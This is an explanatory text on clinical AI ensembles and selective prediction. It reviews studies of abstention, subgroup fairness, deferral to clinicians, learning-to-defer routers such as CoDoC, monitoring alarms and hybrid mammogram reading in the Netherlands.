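The clearest example of models in an ensemble agreeing on wrong answers comes from a 2019 competition to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, six hours before clinicians recognized it. The organizers gave the teams 40,336 intensive-care records from two hospital systems, A and B. They tested the algorithms on 22,761 hidden records from A, B and a third system, C, from which the teams had seen no records. Reyna and Clifford (2020) analysed 70 of the algorithms in *Voting of predictive models for clinical outcomes*.

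The competition scored algorithms by clinical usefulness, and an algorithm that never predicted sepsis would score zero. The five best official entries scored between 0.40 and 0.43 at A and at B. At C they scored between −0.16 and −0.04, so by this measure their alarms there did more harm than good.

Agreement among the algorithms did not reveal this. The best algorithms agreed strongly on most patients at B, where they did well, and at C, where they failed. They agreed less at A, where they also did well. Across the larger set of algorithms, predictions overlapped especially closely at C, which Reyna and Clifford attribute to many algorithms making the same errors. An ensemble of the best algorithms that automated the cases on which they agreed would have given many wrong answers at C.

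The teams worked separately, under rules against collaboration, and their methods ranged from simple regressions to deep networks. This variety did not prevent the drop in performance at C, probably because all the teams had trained their algorithms on data from the same two hospital systems. Some weaker algorithms maintained their performance at C. One scored 0.16 at A, 0.14 at B and 0.19 at C, so useful prediction at C was possible, though not at the level the best entries had reached elsewhere.

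Reyna and Clifford also built a voting system from the algorithms. At hospitals A and B, it followed the majority. At hospital C, it predicted sepsis only if all but one of its members did, because the hospital was new and the algorithms agreed suspiciously well there. Voting improved only modestly on the individual algorithms. They point out that it could have helped more if the algorithms had failed in different ways.

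A hospital that adopts the system should compare how often the models agree with how often they agreed at the original site, and investigate a change in either direction. If disagreement falls from 10% of patients to 4%, the new patients may just be easier cases, but the hospital needs local diagnoses to check.

### Twenty-five conditions in intensive care

A system can also fail for some diseases even when the hospital stays the same. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) used data from a Boston hospital to study models that predict which of 25 conditions an intensive-care patient has. One model used hourly measurements, one used chest X-rays, and three combined both. The researchers trained each model with five random seeds and reported average results, so they tested single models rather than ensembles. The models abstained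 when a prediction's entropy was high.

The best-known combined model, MedFuse, had an average c-statistic of 0.739 over all patients. If abstention worked, the c-statistic should rise as the model declines its most uncertain cases. Averaged over all levels of abstention, it fell to 0.705. The average hides a sharp division between conditions:

| Condition | Share of training patients | c-statistic, all patients | c-statistic, averaged over levels of abstention |
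|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid and electrolyte disorders | 45% | 0.718 | 0.755 |
| Congestive heart failure | 31% | 0.792 | 0.842 |
| Respiratory failure | 28% | 0.817 | 0.872 |
| Shock | 18% | 0.820 | 0.748 |
| Diabetes with complications | 12% | 0.855 | 0.676 |
| Acute cerebrovascular disease, such as stroke | 8% | 0.856 | 0.560 |

Abstention improved the c-statistic for all eight conditions that affected more than 28% of patients. It did so for only two of the 17 rarer conditions, chronic kidney disease and, barely, conduction disorders of the heart. Abstention could reduce performance even on a condition that the model otherwise recognized well. Without abstention, MedFuse recognized acute cerebrovascular disease better than any other condition, but with abstention it no longer did.

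The c-statistic can fall without a larger share of the answers being wrong. When a condition is rare, the predictions with the lowest entropy are nearly all confident "no" answers, and most of them are correct. The model sends patients with a higher predicted risk to a clinician. The few patients with the condition who remain have predicted risks as low as those of healthy patients, so the model can't rank them above the others. The uncertainty score does not flag these missed diagnoses.

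Lechuga López and colleagues blame poor calibration among patients who have the condition. MedFuse's average calibration error was 2 percentage points over all patients, but 49 points among those with the condition. The second figure is misleading because grouping patients by their true diagnosis makes even a well-calibrated model look bad. Suppose 7% of patients have bleeding in the gut and a model gives every patient a risk of 7%. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its prediction is 93 points too low for the patients who are bleeding. MedFuse's error among patients with this condition was 90 points. The models probably failed mainly because they could not identify the patients who had the condition, and recalibration does not fix that.

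Giving patients with rare conditions more weight in training raised MedFuse's average c-statistic with abstention from 0.705 to 0.764, but the gains varied widely by condition. The study covers one hospital, and an ensemble might do better. But an ensemble that ranks patients by the confidence of its averaged prediction would also rank confident "no" predictions as the safest, so a hospital should count missed cases separately for each condition.

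### One threshold for two groups

Clinical models often work better for some groups of patients than for others, even without abstention. In *One Size Fits None* (2025), a model that predicted death had a c-statistic of 0.89 overall, 0.86 for Black patients and for patients over 75, and 0.97 for Hispanic patients. Using a single abstention threshold for all patients can widen such gaps even while it makes the system more accurate overall.

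A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 patients in group A and 200 in group B. The ensemble is less accurate for group B, perhaps because the training data included few such patients. For both groups, the system answers when the average confidence is at least 90%.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| Wrong answers without abstention | 100 (10%) | 40 (20%) | 140 (11.7%) |
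| Deferred | 200 (20%) | 80 (40%) | 280 (23.3%) |
| Answered | 800 | 120 | 920 |
| Wrong among those answered | 24 (3%) | 18 (15%) | 42 (4.6%) |

The overall error rate falls from 11.7% to 4.6%, which would meet a 5% target. But group B's error rate goes from two to five times group A's, and group B accounts for 17% of patients but 43% of automated errors. Patients in group B also wait for a clinician twice as often. The threshold works badly for them because many of the ensemble's errors in that group are high-confidence.

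A stricter threshold for group B would reduce its errors but defer even more of its patients. The hospital can't equalize both the error rate and the deferral rate by moving thresholds unless the ensemble gets better at separating correct from wrong answers in group B. The hospital also needs enough labelled patients from group B to set a separate threshold. For a 5% error limit, that means at least 59 error-free answers from that group.

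### Gaps that researchers have measured

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found this pattern in five datasets, including one of chest X-rays on which a network looked for fluid around the lung. As with the chest drains mentioned earlier, a network can learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease, and then miss patients who may be untreated and most need the diagnosis. As the network abstained more, its overall accuracy rose, but its accuracy for the worst-served group sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell.

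Jones and colleagues checked whether abstention itself favoured some groups by comparing each system with an imaginary one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread its abstentions evenly over the groups. The real systems did substantially worse for the worst-served group. The researchers also proved that, for confidence scores with a certain symmetric pattern, a group's accuracy without abstention determines whether a stricter threshold helps or harms it. When they trained networks to be about equally accurate across groups, abstention improved the results for all the groups. This training requires the developer to know which group each patient in the training data belongs to.

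*Evaluating subgroup disparity using epistemic uncertainty in mammography* (Lu, Lemay and colleagues, 2021) used kappa to measure how well a network's ratings of breast density matched those of radiologists at 33 sites. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When the network declined the most uncertain 25% of cases, kappa rose from 0.646 to 0.682. But with confidence as the uncertainty score, the average gap between racial groups grew from 0.041 to 0.059, and the gap between types of scanner grew from 0.064 to 0.082. With variance as the score, the racial gap grew less, from 0.037 to 0.047, and the scanner gap shrank from 0.061 to 0.040.

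A hospital could therefore choose a score that is slightly worse at ranking errors overall but treats groups more evenly. The evidence for this is thin, because the smallest racial group made up only 0.7% of the patients. When exclusions shrink a small group further, its results vary more by chance, which tends to widen the measured gaps.

Abstention can narrow accuracy gaps between patient groups as well as widen them. *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis* (Mehta, Shui and Arbel, 2023) compared skin lesion models on patients under 60 and patients aged 60 or over. For an ordinary model, the gap narrowed as the model abstained on more of the images it was uncertain about. For a model trained on equal numbers from both age groups, the gap started smaller but widened with abstention. On dermatofibroma, a rare lesion in the dataset, abstaining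 more made this second model less accurate for one of the age groups. A developer who has equalized accuracy between groups therefore has to check the gap again after adding abstention.

Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, found that averaging the predictions of ten networks helped some groups more than others, apparently because the networks' predictions differed more in some groups. Averaging widened several gaps between groups by one to two percentage points on photographs of faces, while the changes on chest X-rays were below one point. They did not study abstention, but if models disagree more about one group, a rule that requires unanimity will send that group's cases to experts more often.

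### Checks before and after the system goes live

A hospital should begin with a silent trial, in which the system runs on local patients but nobody sees its answers. Clinicians diagnose everyone as usual, and the hospital later compares their diagnoses with the system's answers. The trial shows the local abstention rate and error rate, as well as technical faults such as a wrongly cropped image or a blood test reported in different units. It has to include enough patients with the disease. If 5% of patients have it, a trial with 1,000 patients contains about 50 cases. Even if the system wrongly clears none of them, its true miss rate could be as high as 6%.

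The next step is to recalibrate the probabilities on some of these local patients. In the endoscopy study by Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error on the shifted images from 0.172 to 0.036. Isotonic regression, which replaces each predicted probability with an observed frequency while keeping patients in order, reduced it to 0.017. But neither method made the ensemble better at telling abnormal images from normal ones. Temperature scaling keeps patients in the same order of certainty, so a system that answers for the same share of them makes the same errors. After recalibration, a hospital can see how poor the predictions are, and it may then have to defer far more patients or retrain the models.

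The hospital then uses data from other local patients to set new thresholds by the methods described earlier. If no threshold meets the target error rate, the system should not automate any cases there. The TN3K results show why the hospital should not copy the developer's thresholds or assume that a stricter one will be safe.

Before going live, the hospital should report results separately for each group it can identify, including groups defined by sex, age, ethnicity, scanner and rarer diseases. For each group, it should report the number of patients, the share deferred to experts, the error rate among the cases the system answered and the share of diseased patients whom the system wrongly cleared. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing clinical risk models, calculates several measures of fairness that usually can't all be satisfied together, and leaves the hospital to decide which differences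 are unacceptable. It cites earlier work on chest X-rays in which patients who belonged to more than one minority group had the highest rates of missed disease, so the hospital should check combinations of groups too.

Few studies check whether a system works equally well across patient groups. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found four eligible studies, and none compared safety between demographic groups. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* did compare groups when it tested software that screens for diabetic eye disease. The software gave a result for 95.8% of participants, and neither this share nor the software's accuracy differed significantly by sex, race or ethnicity. However, a real difference can easily fail to reach significance when groups are small.

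Once the system is live, the hospital should set an alarm on the abstention rate. If the silent trial found a rate of 30% and the clinic sees 100 patients a day, the number deferred will fall between 17 and 43 on all but about one day in 300 while the underlying rate stays the same, so the alarm can go off outside that range. If the rate doubled, as it did for the thyroid system on TN3K, the alarm would almost certainly go off on the first day. A rise to 35% would trigger it on only about 4% of days. A monthly alarm set the same way, covering 2,000 patients, would detect that smaller rise about 96% of the time, so the hospital needs both alarms.

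The alarm needs a lower limit because a system can also abstain too little. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes software that rejected photographs of only 4 out of 686 eyes. Human graders considered 50 of the 686 ungradable, including 21 with cataracts. By contrast, in one study covered by the review *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, the software rejected 36% of images and the ophthalmologist 16%. The hospital therefore has to take the usual abstention rate from its own trial rather than from the manufacturer.

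A single alarm on the hospital's overall deferral rate can miss a local fault. If a scanner that handles a tenth of the patients starts to produce blurred images and its deferral rate rises from 30% to 60%, the overall rate rises by only three percentage points. Separate limits for each scanner and each large patient group would catch this sooner, although more alarms mean more false ones. Alarms on deferral rates can't detect cases where the models agree on a wrong answer, so random audits of the automated cases have to continue. When an alarm goes off, the safest response is to send every affected patient to a clinician until someone has found the cause.

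## Handing uncertain cases to clinicians

When a system abstains, the patient still needs a diagnosis, and the clinician who makes it can also be wrong. A hospital therefore has to measure the errors of the system and the clinicians together.

### The error rate of the whole service

Write c for the automation rate, r for the selective risk and h for the clinicians' error rate on the deferred cases. The error rate of the whole service is

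E = c × r + (1 − c) × h.

Suppose a system answers for 800 of 1,000 patients, gets 4% of them wrong, and defers the other 200 to clinicians. If it had to answer for those 200, it would get 30% of them wrong. Clinicians also find the deferred cases harder. Working alone, they are wrong about 25% of those patients and 6.25% of the rest, or 10% overall.

| Who decides | Errors on the 800 automated cases | Errors on the 200 deferred cases | Total |
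|---|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 32 | 60 | 92 (9.2%) |
| Clinicians alone | 50 | 50 | 100 (10.0%) |
| Models, with deferral to clinicians | 32 | 50 | 82 (8.2%) |

Deferral changes only the 200 deferred cases, so it reduces total errors only if clinicians make fewer errors on those cases than the models would. Here, 200 reviews prevent ten errors. A planner who applied the clinicians' average error rate of 10% to the deferred cases would expect 20 errors there instead of 50, and 52 in total instead of 82.

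Real reviewers do find the cases that a model gets wrong harder. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 lay people whether wildlife photographs that a system had deferred contained an animal. Without seeing the model's prediction, participants correctly classified 66.3% of the photographs that the model would have got right, but only 50.5% of those it would have got wrong, which is no better than guessing.

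The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the model classified about half of them correctly. Among all the photographs the system deferred, the model classified 57.7% correctly. If participants did equally well on those, they would get about 60% right, only about two percentage points more than the model. Experts might do better, but a hospital has to check that by testing its own clinicians.

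### How clinicians respond to a deferral

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether clinicians decide differently when they know that a model has abstained. Each of the 259 clinicians, recruited in nine US states, read nine written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, in any combination. Each has its own standard treatment, so every case required three treatment decisions.

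The clinicians decided the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of a model's scores and the other 134 to see only the scores that were likely to help. When a score was misleading, the second group instead saw a message that the model deferred to them. This group first had to confirm that a deferral did not mean the disease was present or absent.

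These are the results for the conditions on which the model was mostly wrong:

| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Scores withheld, with a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong scores prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a deferral as a sign that the disease was absent, or paid more attention to the diseases whose scores they could see. They also note that undertreatment may harm these patients more than overtreatment.

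The rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, but the fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. The 55% figure may also exaggerate the harm, because Jabbour and colleagues estimated each row with a separate statistical model, and error rates of 42% and 41% would imply an accuracy of 58% or 59%. Their preregistered main outcome was the accuracy of diagnoses rather than treatments. It was 63% without AI and 62% with the notice. The rise in missed diagnoses from 39% to 46% was not significant.

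The effect also seemed to depend on experience:

| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Scores withheld, with a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 clinicians with earlier experience: correct decisions | 61% | 52% | 61% |
| 78 clinicians with earlier experience: treatments missed | 35% | 38% | 37% |
| 181 clinicians without it: correct decisions | 64% | 52% | 55% |
| 181 clinicians without it: treatments missed | 30% | 43% | 43% |

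Jabbour and colleagues did not test these differences for significance. The experienced clinicians were also older and more often male, and more of them were physicians rather than nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Being a physician probably doesn't explain their better results, because physicians as a group regained only 2 of the 10 percentage points they had lost to the wrong scores. The survey asked about any earlier use of a "clinical decision support tool", which can include much simpler software than AI. Still, the differences give hospitals a reason to train reviewers before the system goes live.

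An ensemble would abstain differently from the system in this study. The study used the known diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold, and only about 10% of the withheld scores were correct. An ensemble has to rely on disagreement among its members, so it defers many cases that the majority gets right and automates the errors on which all members agree. It may also defer the whole patient, in which case no scores for other diseases would draw the clinician's attention. The clinicians in the study were also answering an online survey, without the pressure of treating a real patient.

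### Why simulated results can mislead

In most studies of deferral, researchers use decisions that clinicians made earlier, without AI, for the cases the system defers. This assumes that clinicians would have decided the same way if told that the system had deferred, an assumption that Jabbour and colleagues tested.

In the example with 1,000 patients, a simulation would show 82 errors. Suppose the notice raised the clinicians' error rate on deferred cases from 25% to 32%, matching the seven-point change in treatment accuracy in the study. The service would then make 96 errors, four more than the models alone. Each percentage point of clinician error adds 1 − c points to the service's overall error rate, so a simulated gain can disappear more easily when the system defers many cases.

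The bias could also go the other way, because in the wildlife study, telling people that a case had been deferred made them more accurate. A hospital can test this on its own reviewers by showing a deferral notice for a random half of the deferred cases and comparing the errors, counting missed disease separately from false alarms.

### Learning to defer

A rule based on disagreement depends only on how uncertain the models are, while learning to defer also takes into account how well the clinician is likely to do. The developer collects past cases that have the model's output, a clinician's answer and a confirmed diagnosis, and uses them to train a second model, the router, to assign each new case to the first model or the clinician.

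A disagreement rule and a router can handle the same patient differently. If the models disagree about a blurred scan that clinicians also read no better than chance, a disagreement rule defers it, but a router need not, because deferring wouldn't improve accuracy. If all the models miss a type of fracture that clinicians usually see, a disagreement rule accepts the wrong answer because the models agree. A router could defer such scans if it can distinguish them from others and its training data included enough of them.

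The best-known clinical example is CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*. CoDoC bases its choice on the diagnostic AI's score alone, which can be the average score of an ensemble. It therefore works with commercial software that a hospital is not allowed to change. In outline:

1. The developer collects the AI's score, the clinician's answer and the confirmed result for a set of past patients.
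2. For each score, CoDoC estimates how often a clinician would correct a wrong AI answer and how often a clinician would overturn a right one. It smooths these estimates across similar scores, because few patients have exactly the same one.
3. It marks the range of scores in which the corrections are worth more than the new mistakes.
4. New patients with scores in that range go to a clinician, and the AI answers for the rest.

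Suppose the AI flagged 100 past patients with similar scores as positive, and 30 of them had cancer. Clinicians cleared 50 of the 70 healthy patients but also 6 of the 30 with cancer. Deferring such patients to clinicians would prevent 50 false alarms but miss 6 cancers. That is worthwhile only if a missed cancer is less than 50 / 6, or about 8.3, times as bad as a false alarm.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms, where it could also have reduced the number of readings, and on chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh. Five commercial AI systems had read the X-rays, all more accurately overall than the radiologists. For three of them, CoDoC still raised specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the system clears, by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, while detecting almost the same share of tuberculosis cases. Deferring to a clinician who is less accurate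 overall can therefore improve results if the clinician is more accurate than the model at some of the model's scores. The largest gain meant 50 fewer false alarms per 1,000 people without tuberculosis. Clinicians would have to read about 260 of those 1,000 people's X-rays, if the system defers people without tuberculosis as often as everyone else.

CoDoC did not improve the other two systems. To test whether any rule based on their scores could, the researchers fitted a rule with up to ten separate deferral ranges directly to the test patients. Even with this unfair advantage, the rule gained very little. A hospital could run the same check on its own past cases before paying for reviews.

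All these results come from simulations based on past readings by radiologists who did not know a system would later defer the case to them. The results show that the AI and the clinicians made different mistakes, but not how clinicians would respond to a deferral.

Learning to defer has had mixed results with other recorded readings. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI assistance. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, unaided radiologists 91.9%, and radiologists with AI assistance 92.3%. A router that chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist was right 92.0% of the time. When it could also choose a radiologist with AI assistance, its accuracy rose to 97.5%, and it deferred 38% of cases.

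That gain is surprisingly large. The router did equally well when given only the finding in question, such as fluid around the lung, and nothing about the patient's image, so it must have worked mainly by choosing the best reader for each finding. Sun and colleagues also pooled the answers of different radiologists, so the result doesn't show how a single reviewer would do. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* offers a simpler case for combining strengths. On liver scans, radiologists were better at recognizing cirrhosis and the model was better at recognizing early scarring. The combined system needed 74% to 92% fewer radiologist assessments.

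### What to show the reviewer

A hospital can show the reviewer nothing but the case, or add a notice of deferral, the models' votes or the diagnoses that a minority of models suggested. Bondi and colleagues compared four displays. Each participant judged 80 deferred photographs, 20 with each display:

| Information shown with the photograph | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| Notice that the model had deferred | 61.9% |
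| The model's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

The last two figures follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues report. They think the notice helped because participants concentrated harder on photographs they expected to be difficult. The prediction did harm because participants followed it more when it was wrong. When they saw only the prediction, their accuracy rose by 5.1 points on photographs the model had right and fell by 8.7 points on those it had wrong.

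The notice helped lay people answer one yes-or-no question about a photograph, but increased missed treatments among clinicians considering three diseases. Bondi and colleagues did not expect their results to hold for other tasks and levels of expertise. A hospital that uses a notice should at least word it so that nobody can mistake it for a negative result, for example, by stating that the disease has not been ruled out.

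None of these studies tested showing reviewers a split vote. A split vote gives the reviewer more information than a notice does, but a vote of four to one also reveals the majority's answer. Black and colleagues' results for votes in which only one model disagreed showed that this answer is often wrong in deferred cases, and the results for wrong predictions suggest that some reviewers would follow it anyway.

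Experts do not always follow a score. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, the researchers had two equally accurate models score 19,545 college applications and randomly chose which score to show admissions officers for each one. The models put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, but showing the more favorable score did not noticeably raise an applicant's chance of admission. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and used the score as only a rough guide. The clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues had detailed case records too, yet wrong scores lowered their accuracy by 12 points.

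*Leveraging imperfection with MEDLEY* (Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane, 2026) proposes showing clinicians the minority diagnoses as well as the majority one. The design uses a panel of models from different developers, each with a description of its training data. In Karolinska Institutet's *A new paradigm for medical AI* (2026), Abtahi says the team hopes to avoid overloading clinicians by first showing only the diagnosis most models agree on and an indication of how uncertain it is. Clinicians can open the alternatives when a case seems difficult.

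They tried this with more than 30 language models on invented cases. In one case, a single model trained on data from the Eastern Mediterranean suggested a genetic condition that all the others had missed. A majority vote can discard a suggestion like this, but the example doesn't show how often a minority diagnosis would mislead a clinician. Thirty models could produce many false leads, each of which might mean another test for the patient. Abtahi calls for trials that compare clinicians using the full panel with clinicians using one model or none, but none has taken place yet.

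Until there is better evidence, a cautious approach is for reviewers to record their own diagnosis before they see any of the models' votes or alternatives. The hospital could then measure whether seeing this information leads reviewers to change right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones.

### A list of only difficult cases

Deferral also changes the mix of patients that reviewers see. In the thyroid study by Sadib and colleagues, 71.5% of all images showed cancer, but only 45% of those sent to radiologists did. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found the opposite shift on chest X-rays. Only about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the systems deferred 10% of all test images, they deferred 38% to 48% of those with a collapsed lung. If the condition was equally rare in the test set, between 12% and 16% of the images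 sent to reviewers would have shown it.

Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people to classify 150 deferred images of galaxies as smooth or not. Participants who saw a very uneven mix were less accurate on the more common type, whichever it was. This may be because people expect a balanced mix and start to doubt their judgment after a long run of identical answers. This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis, and radiologists, who are used to mostly normal scans, may react differently. But the result means that the clinicians' error rate h can change when the hospital changes its deferral rule, even if the cases are no harder.

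Difficult cases also take longer to review, so deferring only those reduces the workload by less than it reduces the number of cases. Bondi and colleagues estimated that people would need at most 3 hours a month to check the 1% of photographs their system deferred, compared with 302 hours to check all of them. The 302 hours assumes ten seconds for every photograph, but they estimated that an easy one takes one second. With one second for each easy photograph, the total would be about 33 hours, and the deferred 1% would account for more than 8% of that time. Similarly, if a hospital defers 20% of its cases and each takes twice as long as one of the others, reviewers still do a third of the original work.

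A day of difficult cases may also tire reviewers and make them less accurate. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes a router that adapts to changes in an expert's accuracy over the working week. On chest X-rays, the router raised the average c-statistic of the combined system from 0.791 to 0.835. At the expert's best times, the combined system was almost perfect. A hospital can't expect that from real radiologists, so the gain would probably be smaller in practice.

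Clinicians could, over time, lose skills they no longer practise. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of this in only one study, which covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In the three months before their centres introduced AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the following three months, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI. Differences between the patients or the seasons could explain part of the fall. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* also cites a prospective trial that found neither a loss nor a gain in skill.

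These endoscopists still examined every patient themselves. Automation would remove the easy cases altogether, and trainees might never learn what an ordinary scan looks like. A hospital could counter this by mixing the random audit cases, unmarked, into the reviewers' list, so that reviewers see some ordinary cases while they check the system. The hospital then could not tell reviewers which cases had been deferred, because that would reveal which ones were difficult for the system.

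### When there are too few reviewers

Waiting times rise steeply as reviewers approach their limit. Suppose one radiologist needs an average of ten minutes for a deferred case and can therefore handle six an hour. If cases arrive at random and the time per case varies widely, a standard queueing formula gives these average waits:

| Deferred cases per hour | Average wait before review |
|---|---|
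| 4 | 20 minutes |
| 5 | 50 minutes |
| 5.5 | 110 minutes |
| 6 | The queue keeps growing |

An increase of only 10% in deferred cases, from 5 to 5.5 an hour, more than doubles the wait. Moving to a new scanner or hospital can raise the deferral rate by much more than 10%, as it did for the thyroid system on images from elsewhere.

*MPD2-Router* (Zhan, 2026) describes a router for glaucoma screening that takes staffing into account. It chooses among 12 experts according to their availability and reliability, spreads the work among them and keeps deferrals within a set limit. If no expert is available, the AI's answer stands. Zhan reports lower costs from errors than with the AI alone, but only one of the three image collections tested included ophthalmologists' own diagnoses.

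Letting the AI's answer stand is a risky default because it automates the cases on which the system is least reliable. Suppose the reviewers in the example with 1,000 patients have time for only 150 of the 200 deferred cases. If the models answer the other 50 and get 30% wrong, they add 15 errors. The system then makes 47 errors in 850 automated answers, and its selective risk rises from 4% to 5.5%. A guarantee that covered only the original 800 answers no longer applies.

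If a disease develops slowly, it is usually safer to let the patient wait, provided reviewers start with the cases where delay would do the most harm. Urgent cases need a clinician on call or the procedure the hospital used before it had the system. The hospital can also shorten the queue by loosening the threshold for automation, but only to a setting it has already tested on its own patients.

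## Judging the evidence from screening, registries and clinics

Anyone offering a hospital an automated system will usually have a study that supports it. The more closely the study's conditions resembled real use, the more weight it deserves.

### From test images to daily use

The common kinds of evidence, from the least realistic to the most, are:

1. Benchmark images. Developers test the system on a collection that someone assembled for research, in which disease is often far more common than in a clinic.
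2. A retrospective replay. Researchers run the system on the records of past patients and calculate what would have happened if it had made some of the decisions.
3. A silent trial. The system runs on new patients as they arrive, but nobody acts on its answers.
4. A prospective trial. Researchers plan a comparison in advance and carry it out on new patients, ideally with chance deciding who gets the new procedure.
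5. Routine use. The hospital relies on the system and keeps counting its errors.

Routine use provides the most realistic evidence, but without a comparison group a hospital can't tell whether the system or something else changed its results. A randomized trial is better for identifying the cause, but it may be too small or too short to catch rare errors and slow changes, which are easier to find in routine use.

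Most studies of ensembles, including the thyroid study, used benchmark images. Evidence from closer to clinical practice comes mainly from systems that use the score of a single model or product to decide which cases to send to experts.

### Forty thousand Dutch mammograms

In the Dutch breast screening programme, two radiologists read every mammogram. Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center and her colleagues investigated which examinations an AI system could take over. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes their retrospective study of 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. Screening had found 332 cancers, and another 34, known as interval cancers, were diagnosed between screening rounds. The researchers chose their thresholds using data from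 half of the women and tested those thresholds on the other half.

The system gave each examination a probability of malignancy and an uncertainty score. If the uncertainty was above one threshold, two radiologists read the mammogram. Otherwise the system decided alone, recalling the woman for further tests if the probability was above a second threshold. Radiologists would have read 61.9% of the examinations. The combined service would have found 6.6 cancers and recalled 23.7 women per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 and 23.9 for ordinary double reading.

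*AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* gives two further comparisons. An AI working alone, set to find about as many cancers as the radiologists, would have recalled 52.8 women per 1,000. A simpler scheme, in which the AI cleared women with low scores and radiologists read the rest of the mammograms, would have left them 91.1% of the examinations. The second comparison is biased in favour of the uncertainty score because the AI in the simpler scheme could only clear women. It could therefore lose cancers that the radiologists had found but never add any. In the Dutch scheme the AI could also recall women, and any cancer it found that the radiologists had missed would make up for one it lost.

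The researchers tested eight measures of uncertainty on a single network, not an ensemble. Some used only its probability, and others used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network on the same image many times and switches off random parts of the network each time. Three measures allowed some automation without worse results. The best was the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious region.

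The same group had tried a related technique, which skips random layers of the network, on 734 examinations, half of them with cancer. *Estimating deep learning model uncertainty of breast lesion classification* (Verboom, Kroes and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network detected 92.1% of malignant regions overall. Among the half of the regions with the lowest uncertainty, it detected 96.9% when uncertainty was measured by variance and 97.1% when it was measured by entropy. The Dutch work supports deferring uncertain cases, but all these runs use one set of trained weights, so they can't show whether a separately trained network would disagree, or whether consensus between models would be a better way to choose which cases to defer.

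The number of cancers was also small. The system decided about 7,900 of the test examinations on its own, and from the reported rates about 77 of those women had cancer. At the same rate of false alarms, the AI detected 85.4% of these cancers and the radiologists 88.9%. The difference is about three cancers, too few to tell whether the AI is worse. Of the cancers that screening had found, the AI would have missed only one through a confident error. It was an early, non-invasive cancer that one of the two radiologists had also read as normal.

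### Why old readings cannot show what radiologists would do

Like the simulations of deferral described earlier, the replay used decisions that radiologists had made without knowing which cases an AI would defer. If the system were deployed, they would see only the uncertain examinations, which more often show dense breasts. Verboom told the news site AuntMinnie that the radiologists had made more mistakes on these examinations (Allegretto, *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*). The old records can't show whether radiologists would make even more mistakes after hours of reading only uncertain examinations, or fewer because they were more alert.

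The mix of healthy and sick women would probably not matter much here, because cancer was about as common among the uncertain examinations (8.6 per 1,000) as among all of them. Reading time is a bigger problem, because the replay did not measure it. If an uncertain mammogram took one and a half times as long to read as a certain one, the hospital would save 29% of reading time rather than 38%. If the radiologists could see the AI's opinion, its mistakes might mislead them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports experimental results consistent with this automation bias.

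In the replay, 19% of the recalled women would have been recalled without a radiologist looking at their images. Verboom says that most women in screening programmes prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and suggests that radiologists could review the AI's recalls too. The AI's recalls amount to about 4.5 per 1,000 examinations, so this would raise the share of examinations that radiologists read only from 61.9% to about 62.4%. Verboom also told AJMC (2025) that the figures probably would not apply directly to the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. Her team is planning a prospective study.

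### A thousand models for pathology reports

Cancer registries are a rare example of both a large ensemble and automation in daily use. Their staff read pathology reports and assign standard codes for the organ, the part of the organ (subsite), the side of the body, the tissue type (histology) and whether the tumour is malignant (behaviour). Several US registries require a model to be right 97% of the time on a standard test set before they deploy it.

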